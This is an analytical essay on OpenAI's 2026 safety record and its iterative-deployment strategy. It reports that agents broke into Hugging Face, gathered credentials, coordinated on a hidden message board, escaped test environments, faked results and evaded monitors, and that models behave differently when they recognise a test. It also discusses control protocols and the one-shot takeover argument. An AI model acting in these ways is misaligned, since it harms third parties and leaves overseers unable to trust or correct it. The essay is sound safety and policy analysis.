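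OpenAI could have stopped the agents much sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or what the agents had been doing on it. Within days the agents had set up another one, and between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on July 19, at least seven weeks after the team's first observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice some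 warning signs and to act on others.

Somebody noticed the failure in late May, as condition 2 requires. But noticing helps only if someone who understands the failure and can stop the work hears about it. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when its testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update and the company released it anyway.

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another group that studies dangerous AI behavior, investigate at the company for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period includes the attack, but not the missed warnings in May and June or most of the following week, when the agents turned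 back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. It had already documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

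A blog post titled *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complained that the company thought its problem was "mostly prosaic". Much of the problem was prosaic, since OpenAI had set impossible tasks, accidentally rewarded cheating, and failed to pass on a warning. But some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group, and they often trusted goals that other agents gave them. Fixing the tests and the reporting lines would not necessarily prevent this behavior.

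OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, agreed that it was a major warning but thought it might also be the last. This concern is worth taking seriously because investigators could reconstruct the attack thanks to the reasoning the agents wrote out and the readable messages they left each other. OpenAI's tests of Astra have already shown that a newer model can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning.

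### The two training pauses

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In its August 18 announcement, it said its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested models' behavior in smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any of its AI development because of safety concerns.

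OpenAI gave the break-in, Astra's possible Critical rating and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for slowing down. But it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The dates suggest that a Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework did not force the two-week pause. Kahn places the pause in late July, and OpenAI announced on August 7 that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The framework then led to a separate stop on parts of the Astra work.

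OpenAI seems to have begun its most important pause on its own judgment, without a published rule that required it. That is to its credit, but without such a rule it could also decide not to pause. Neither August announcement mentions the 2023 promise. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also gave no date for resuming the largest run.

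The pause also tested Alexander's doubt that companies which had raced for years would slow down together when it mattered. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, since eWeek reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of models getting into real organizations' systems during tests. The leading companies did sign a letter about "pacing the frontier", but Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

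On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent layers. This time it had announced that it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and then had testers attack the system again.

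Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient, which is clearly right about containment. The company had still not fully applied the lesson of July in September. Detection time had fallen from seven weeks to 15 minutes, but staff still responded slowly by the August rules, which gave them 30 minutes.

Unlike an unauthorized question to a chatbot, other incidents caused harm. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases of agents acting without permission on the internet. Kahn reported that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that some leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The September 20 case was the first OpenAI disclosed that took place after it discovered the Hugging Face attack. But Transluce, an independent research company, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange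 on September 19 and 20.

Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, less than a quarter of the roughly 110 days in which AI time horizons double, according to METR. Some work stayed on hold for longer, and other work continued throughout. The pauses were long enough for OpenAI to repair particular faults in its systems, but much too short to help schools, legislatures or the maintainers of open-source software catch up, and OpenAI did not present them as a way to do so.

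### GPT-6.1 Astra and the burden of proof

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users asked for without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

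This is the clearest case of OpenAI doing what it promised in 2023. It gave up a planned release, despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead, because of the model's own conduct rather than what a criminal might do with it. Deception is not one of the three abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks, but the decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. If that promise played a part in the decision, then what OpenAI learned from a public failure in 2025 helped it stop a different model with a different fault, which would be about as good an example of condition 1 as the record offers.

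Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from outside experts, who welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

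Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical. He thought slowing down was beside the point, and that the more AI companies talk about it, "the less change we see". This was a little unfair to OpenAI, since shelving a model is a real change. His main argument, that governments should set enforceable limits, is stronger. OpenAI did not say how much deception it would have accepted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have shelved a slightly less deceptive model, or this one if a rival had been further ahead.

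On the same day, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases. A safety case usually concerns whether a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI wants the safety case made earlier, while a model is still in training. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents.

A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under the 2023 promise, OpenAI would keep releasing models until someone showed that the downsides outweighed the upsides. With a safety case, the company must first make the argument for safety, and it stops if the argument fails. This largely answers Brundage's worry that OpenAI would demand too much evidence of danger.

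OpenAI said that safety cases for AI could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This admission is significant because OpenAI's case for deployment rests on the continuous view. If each new level brings complexity that the last one lacked, developers cannot count on evidence from the last level.

Lehane expressed the new attitude in September, when he wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". He also wrote that developers should put certain safety standards first if meeting them required slowing the growth of capabilities. In 2023, Altman had hoped only that safety progress would rise relative to capability progress, without requiring either to wait for the other. Lehane's principle is better because it gives safety priority when the two conflict. Someone must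 still decide how much confidence is enough, and people who work for a developer may become confident more easily when a launch date is near.

### The November rules

OpenAI put much of this into practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18. As 日本時事新聞 explained, the document divided a model's life into three stages and matched the main safeguards to each.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
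|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff's ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack, its code and its infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | A far wider range of users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of suspicious use afterward |

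Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

OpenAI's rules are now strictest for research. In October, the company announced that it was cutting off internet access for frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It has teams of its own strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses before a model in training does. A central system called Control Room, announced on November 9, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to write an off switch. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

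OpenAI gave several reasons for being strict at this stage. Models in research have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a scale no customer would, as when 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. These reasons are sensible, but they almost reverse the picture of 2023, when release to the public was the moment of greatest exposure. The company now considers an unfinished model in its own laboratory to be the one that most needs containment.

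Moving a model from research to internal deployment may be the hardest step, and OpenAI describes it as a major change in risk. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. In internal deployment, the model leaves its isolated environment, so much more depends on its alignment, and it can affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models. The review between the two stages therefore has to establish that the model can be trusted outside isolation. The tests include attempts to catch it evading restrictions and replays of past work by OpenAI's coding agents. Like Deployment Simulation, these replays reveal common faults better than rare ones or those that come with new abilities.

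OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Iterative deployment should produce a quick replacement when it works, because the company finds a fault, withholds the model and fixes the problem in the next one. Developers could also produce one by training the next model to pass the tests that the last one failed. Barez's standard would distinguish the two cases because it requires evidence that the improvement holds in situations the tests did not cover.

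### When the learning moves indoors

In the original argument for iterative deployment, both the company and society learn from each release. In 2026, however, OpenAI learned many of its most important lessons about misbehaving agents from models that the public could not use. A small group of employees can try out a dangerous model without exposing a billion users to it, and the company can stop using it at once. OpenAI was able to discover that the long-running model got around restrictions without risking harm to the public, such as delusions encouraged by a model's flattery.

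But outsiders are good at noticing problems. ChatGPT's users exposed the GPT-4o update within days by comparing its answers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert led to an investigation. It could do this only because the agents had attacked its systems. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, only OpenAI could have seen them, and it had already missed several chances to do so.

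The public then depends on the company to report what it finds. Under the November rules, any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This is better than leaving the decision to whoever was responsible for the mistake, but the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The law may not require disclosure. The Next Web reported that Europe's reporting rules might not apply to the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face attack. Lehane has called for a legal duty to notify organizations promptly when a developer's model breaches their security. That duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack but not a failure that stayed inside OpenAI.

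Outside testing has the same blind spot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that third parties have mostly tested models from the outside, shortly before release, while much of the risk depends on how developers use the models internally. It recommends that independent assessors work inside companies continuously, examining agents' monitoring, permissions and security, and the models' alignment. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise an alarm. OpenAI's November pilot with four outside organizations is a limited start on this.

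One of those assessors, Apollo Research, studies deceptive behavior in AI. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026), Apollo points out that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers build these monitors from their own internal models. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may share that agent's blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure. Apollo wants independent evaluators to test whether a company would notice an agent trying to subvert its monitor and properly disclose the incident.

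Some employees of AI companies think that even more of this work should stay internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at both companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't establish how widely their colleagues agree. But they describe a situation that the statements of 2023 and 2025 barely addressed, in which a developer keeps building more capable systems after it has stopped thinking it can release them.

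OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The summer's events support this claim, since OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

A company could keep its best model internal and share only the results, such as new medicines or mathematical proofs, much as OpenAI had suggested in March 2025. People would get some of the benefits, with fewer opportunities for misuse. They would also learn a little about what AI could do, as they did when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But hospitals and police forces would learn almost nothing from a published proof about living with the system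 that produced it.

Meanwhile, the gap between the models people know and the models that exist would keep growing. If a rival then released a comparable system, or someone stole the weights, society would have to absorb several years of progress at once. Gradual release was supposed to prevent this, the sudden transition that Altman warned about in 2023.

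## Superhuman systems and what critics say the statements omit

Every failure described so far involved AI that people could switch off. OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and deactivated one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Critics such as Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect iterative deployment to fail with the first system that people cannot switch off. OpenAI has written about this problem since 2023, but these critics think it has no adequate plan for it.

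### OpenAI's statements on superintelligence

In a May 2023 statement signed by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI wrote that the possibility of existential risk meant "we can't just be reactive". This is a large concession from a company that defends learning by experience. The founders offered three ideas. First, leading developers could coordinate, perhaps by capping how much AI's capabilities grow each year. Second, an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could inspect the largest projects and restrict what they release. Third, someone would have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called "an open research question". They thought it would be hard to stop superintelligence from being built, because that might take a global surveillance regime and even that could fail.

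In March 2025, OpenAI hoped to use AI's growing intelligence to align superintelligence but admitted that nobody had yet proved this would work. It expected evidence from more capable systems to settle the matter and said the evidence might change its approach. That November, OpenAI said that nobody should deploy a superintelligence they could not robustly align and control. It also suggested that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. That decision would come as AI got close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

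By June 2026, OpenAI was saying that it would need AI working alongside its staff "to make sufficient progress on alignment" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki made an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They also wanted an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when safety or society needed time to catch up.

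Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was much more worried three months later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" and wrote that he strongly expected the current pace of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He sees generalization as the fundamental difficulty of alignment, because developers teach a model values in training, but the model is then used in situations unlike any it trained on. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. He wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of when values would generalize, and probably could not develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

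Pachocki concluded that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". None of the eight statements from 2023 to 2025 is this frank. But he did not say how long developers could continue at that pace, or what result would convince him that faster scaling was safe again.

### The proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

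On November 30, 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles. There should be "evolving limits" on the gap between superintelligence and people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

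This differs from the 2023 idea of a cap on annual growth, which would give people more time to respond (condition 4) but still let AI reach any given level eventually. A cap on the level could keep AI below the point at which people can no longer recover from a failure (condition 3). Altman and Brockman therefore came closer to answering their critics than the earlier statement did. They also wrote that they would rather "never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control by building it, and they asked every leading developer to commit to the same.

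A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI proposed perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models.

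Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that perplexity fell by about 2% a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 14% a year after that (about 0.022 and 0.156 a year in log perplexity).

The same scores show why perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, scored almost the same. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by training models to reason after pretraining. A regulator who tracked only perplexity would have seen almost no progress. Scores are also hard to compare between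 companies because each divides text into pieces differently. Mowshowitz still thought the measure was useful. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred it to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to developers that broke it. Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about limits that loosen as confidence grows, because a confident developer could always argue for loosening them. But he underrates the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer at each step.

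Altman and Brockman did give one criterion for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. By that criterion the threshold may be close. Pachocki had already written in September that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning.

### The one-shot argument

Soares raised the one-shot problem in his comments on the 2023 draft, but the fullest versions of the argument are in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that he and Soares published in 2025. It can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

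1. An AI system could become capable enough to take control from people and keep it. If that system's goals were badly wrong, people could not correct the mistake afterward.
2. Developers can experiment only on systems below that level, and many of the worst problems do not appear there.
3. A misaligned system that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win.
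4. AI could pass the dangerous level quickly, and several developers are trying to build such systems, so nobody can count on a long wait.
5. Therefore, the first system able to take control must be safe before anyone has experience of such a system.

Each premise denies one of the conditions that iterative deployment needs.

| Premise | Condition it denies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss of control is permanent | 3. Failures are survivable | Nobody can roll back the system |
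| 2. The worst problems appear late | 1. Lessons carry over | Methods that worked on weaker systems fail on this one |
| 3. Misaligned systems behave well at first | 2. Failures show | Tests and early releases look reassuring |
| 4. Capabilities rise quickly | 4. There is time to respond | The next system arrives before developers understand the last |

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. If losing control is permanent, developers have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", however much they learn beforehand and however slowly AI improves. The other premises are reasons to expect them to fail. The book divides the problem into "Before", when an AI could not defeat humanity if it tried, and "After", when it could. It compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

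The division is probably less sharp in practice than in the argument. A system's ability to take control depends not only on its intelligence but also on the world's defenses, how many copies are running and what other AI systems do. A misaligned system could also overestimate itself and try too early, which would be a survivable and very informative failure. OpenAI's agents had no prospect of taking over when they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned a good deal from the incident. A pessimist would reply that developers will train away clumsy attempts like this one until only careful ones remain.

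The argument also does not establish how likely failure is. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, but that forecast requires the other premises to hold strongly. People sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon after earlier missions had rehearsed almost every part of the flight. Unlike a lunar module, however, an AI system could recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

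### Tests that models recognize

An AI model may deliberately withhold or distort information that its user or developer would want. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this behavior, which they called covert actions. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consider written rules against it before acting, then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

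The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models committed fewer covert actions if they were aware of being tested and more if they were not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the thirtyfold improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests rather than becoming more honest.

Models now recognize tests far more often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AISI, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real but never when it recognizes a test, testers would see the following:

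| Share of tests the model recognizes | Misbehavior that testers see | Tests needed, on average, to see one case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 96% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 20,000 |

In the third row, the model would misbehave 25 times as often in real use as in the tests.

This is a worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea or behave the same way regardless, and AISI's 96% does not measure how often the thought changed the model's behavior. A model might also suspect a test during much of its real work and behave well there too, but that would help only until it met an opportunity it was sure no tester could have faked.

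OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in the data or in a simulated tool's responses can reveal the test. OpenAI now supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using other AI agents to look for misbehavior.

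Deployment Simulation avoids part of this problem by using real conversations, but no past conversation contains a real chance to take and keep control of OpenAI's servers. Testers have to invent that situation, which makes it easier for a model to recognize as a test.

Monitoring is the obvious backup when tests become unreliable, but it is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected in May.

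Pachocki explained why this is happening to OpenAI's main method, reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because a model trained under such pressure could learn to hide bad intentions. It hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly so that it would never have to make that reasoning presentable. But agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

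This evidence undermines the inference from good test results to good behavior, which iterative deployment depends on more as the systems get more dangerous. It does not prove premise 3. Nobody has shown that a model behaved well in a test as part of a plan to take control later, and a model could recognize tests simply because they look artificial.

### Less time between systems

Condition 4 would also be harder to meet if AI did most of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few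 days.

The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as days of research output. An agent can run for a day without producing anything of value. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI itself did not expect research to speed up as much as these measures had.

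Whatever AI cannot do becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a new system takes 12 months of research, and AI makes a share *s* of the work ten times faster. The research then takes 12 × ((1 − *s*) + *s*/10) months.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Time to the next system |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 50% | 6.6 months |
| 90% | 2.3 months |
| 99% | 1.3 months |

With 50% of the work automated, even infinitely fast AI could not bring the time below six months. The largest effects come when AI takes over the last tasks that people do. With 90% automated, research would be more than five times as fast. The Preparedness Framework counts about that speed as Critical if it lasts for several months. OpenAI spent over six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. If research were five times as fast and a developer spent that long on each system, two more systems would be waiting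 before it finished making the first one safer.

Limited computing power could slow this down, since experiments need chips no matter how quickly AI can propose them. But restrictions on one model may not slow a company much. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the share of chips going to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and greater use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. Under a limit on only the most dangerous model, a developer could still use the same chips to build its successor by other means.

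Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is better than nothing, but it is short compared with the seven weeks or more OpenAI took to follow up the first signs of what became the Hugging Face attack.

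OpenAI acknowledged that it does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it could be done safely. The company nevertheless reported strong progress toward its automated researcher. These positions are compatible if people keep directing the research. But judging by the table, developers would gain most from automating the last human tasks, so the pressure to do so would grow as they got closer.

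### Christiano on slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, has given some of the most careful answers to Yudkowsky. He agrees that AI could permanently take power from people, but disagrees about how suddenly it will gain that ability and how much developers can learn before it does.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the economy grows now. A slow takeoff would still be faster than anything people have lived through, but the world would already look very strange before the most extreme changes began.

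He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before the best one. Before an AI that is superb at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and developers will already be using that one because it is worth money. By the time the superb version arrives, its predecessors will have sped up research, changed the economy and strengthened people's defenses, so no single system would catch the world unprepared.

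Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are not enormously different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilization. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, so it could leave that ability undeveloped until a small change suddenly increased it a lot. He argued that AI companies are much less likely to miss such an easy gain because they are trying directly to make useful systems.

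OpenAI's own figures support Christiano on this point. The company had agents moderately useful for research well before it had an automated researcher, and their use grew over months. This is good evidence against a version of premise 4 in which AI goes from useless at research to unstoppable in one step. It also supports OpenAI's view that AI progress is continuous.

But a smooth curve may not give people the warning they need. Yudkowsky had long argued that progress can look gradual on a measure picked in hindsight, even if it didn't feel gradual at the time. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, he remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This seems right, and the phase changes that Mowshowitz described pose the same difficulty. Developers can know that the next model will be a little better at predicting text without knowing that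 it will be able to break out of its test environment.

Gradual change can also be too fast. Christiano's definition would still be met if a new system arrived every few weeks, each only modestly better than the last. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continued, though they might not. He added that Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, had gone on a podcast to warn about this.

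### Christiano on learning before the critical try

Christiano's second reply bears more directly on iterative deployment. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, he agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing useful about alignment beforehand from experiments and failures. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims.

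He argues that researchers can study a danger without facing it in full. For instance, they can deliberately train a small model to deceive people and see whether others can catch it. They can also test whether they understand a model's internals well enough to predict its behavior, and keep working if they don't. In the 2025 work on covert actions, for example, the researchers used models that could not have taken control of anything, and still found a weakness in their own tests.

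This is a strong reply to premise 2. Some problems could plausibly stay hidden, since a model cannot exploit an opportunity it is too weak to notice, but it is implausible that all the important ones do. Cheating, deception, evasion of monitors and cooperation among agents had all appeared by the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected problems of this kind, and developers can now study them directly.

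The reply leaves open how researchers would know they had learned enough. An ordinary technology fails until engineers fix the problem. Christiano acknowledged that alignment is different, because nothing forces a developer to solve it before building a more capable system. A company could misread its experiments, or understand them and carry on anyway. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

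Christiano's argument supports learning from weaker systems, but it helps OpenAI's case less than it might seem to, because much of that learning can take place in a laboratory without any public release. The argument also makes the stopping rule more important. If experience with weak systems is useful but cannot certify a strong one, a developer has to decide in advance what it must understand before it continues. The general statements on iterative deployment do not include such a rule.

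### Using stronger models to align their successors

OpenAI replies that people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves, because each generation of AI would help align the next. By 2025 the company had taken early steps, using AI-written critiques and using one model's reasoning to improve that model's alignment. People would need to understand and trust only the current system, and each system would need to be only slightly better at safety research than the one before.

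Pachocki observed that progress on alignment has usually been linked to progress on AI in general. Training on human preferences made early chatbots far more useful as well as better behaved, and nobody could read a chain of thought until developers had built reasoning models. If this pattern continues, a developer that stopped improving its models would also lose some of the best new ways to make them safe. Checking a proposed alignment method may be easier than inventing one, and AI could generate far more proposals than OpenAI's staff could.

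The plan depends on a period in which AI is capable enough to do alignment research that people cannot do quickly enough, but not yet capable enough to defeat them. Christiano expects such a period because he expects research skill to grow gradually. Yudkowsky doubts that it will be of much use. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people could not safely check the outputs that would matter most, since a proposal beyond their understanding might contain a flaw or a trap. A computer can verify a proof that the answer to a math problem is correct, but there can be no such proof that a training method will keep working on a system nobody has built yet.

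Errors could also accumulate along the chain. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance that alignment survives ten generations is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 95% per generation, it is about 60%. For alignment to have a 95% chance of surviving ten generations, each handover would need about a 99.5% chance of success. Real errors need not be permanent, because people or a better-aligned model might find and correct them. But people will find fewer of them if new generations arrive every few weeks.

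Kahn saw a circular argument in Pachocki's essay, which answered the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defenses against dangerous AI, though he also wanted developers to slow down. The argument is not necessarily circular, because a well-aligned model that finds and fixes software flaws could make the world safer from a badly aligned one, just as a vaccine laboratory can handle a virus to protect people from it. It becomes circular if developers build the defensive model before they can tell whether it is aligned, which Pachocki's own account of monitoring suggests is getting harder. Pachocki added that the need for defenses must not become an excuse for recklessness, and warned that alignment might not outpace general intelligence by enough.

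OpenAI is probably right that it will need AI's help, and it has shown that current models can provide some, but not that the help it needs will arrive before the danger. If it doesn't, a developer that had been relying on that help would have to stop when its models were most valuable.

### What is missing, and what is only unplanned

OpenAI's statements cover superhuman systems and most of the other subjects critics raise, but they usually lack a way to act on them. Critics go too far when they suggest that the statements leave out superhuman systems.

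| What OpenAI has said | What it would need to become a plan |
|---|---|
| No one should deploy superintelligence without robust alignment and control | A test of robust alignment that a model cannot pass by recognizing it |
| An international authority should inspect the most capable systems | A government willing to propose one, and an interim rule until it exists |
| Developers should slow down when safety requires it | A measurement that triggers the slowdown, and someone outside the company to take it |
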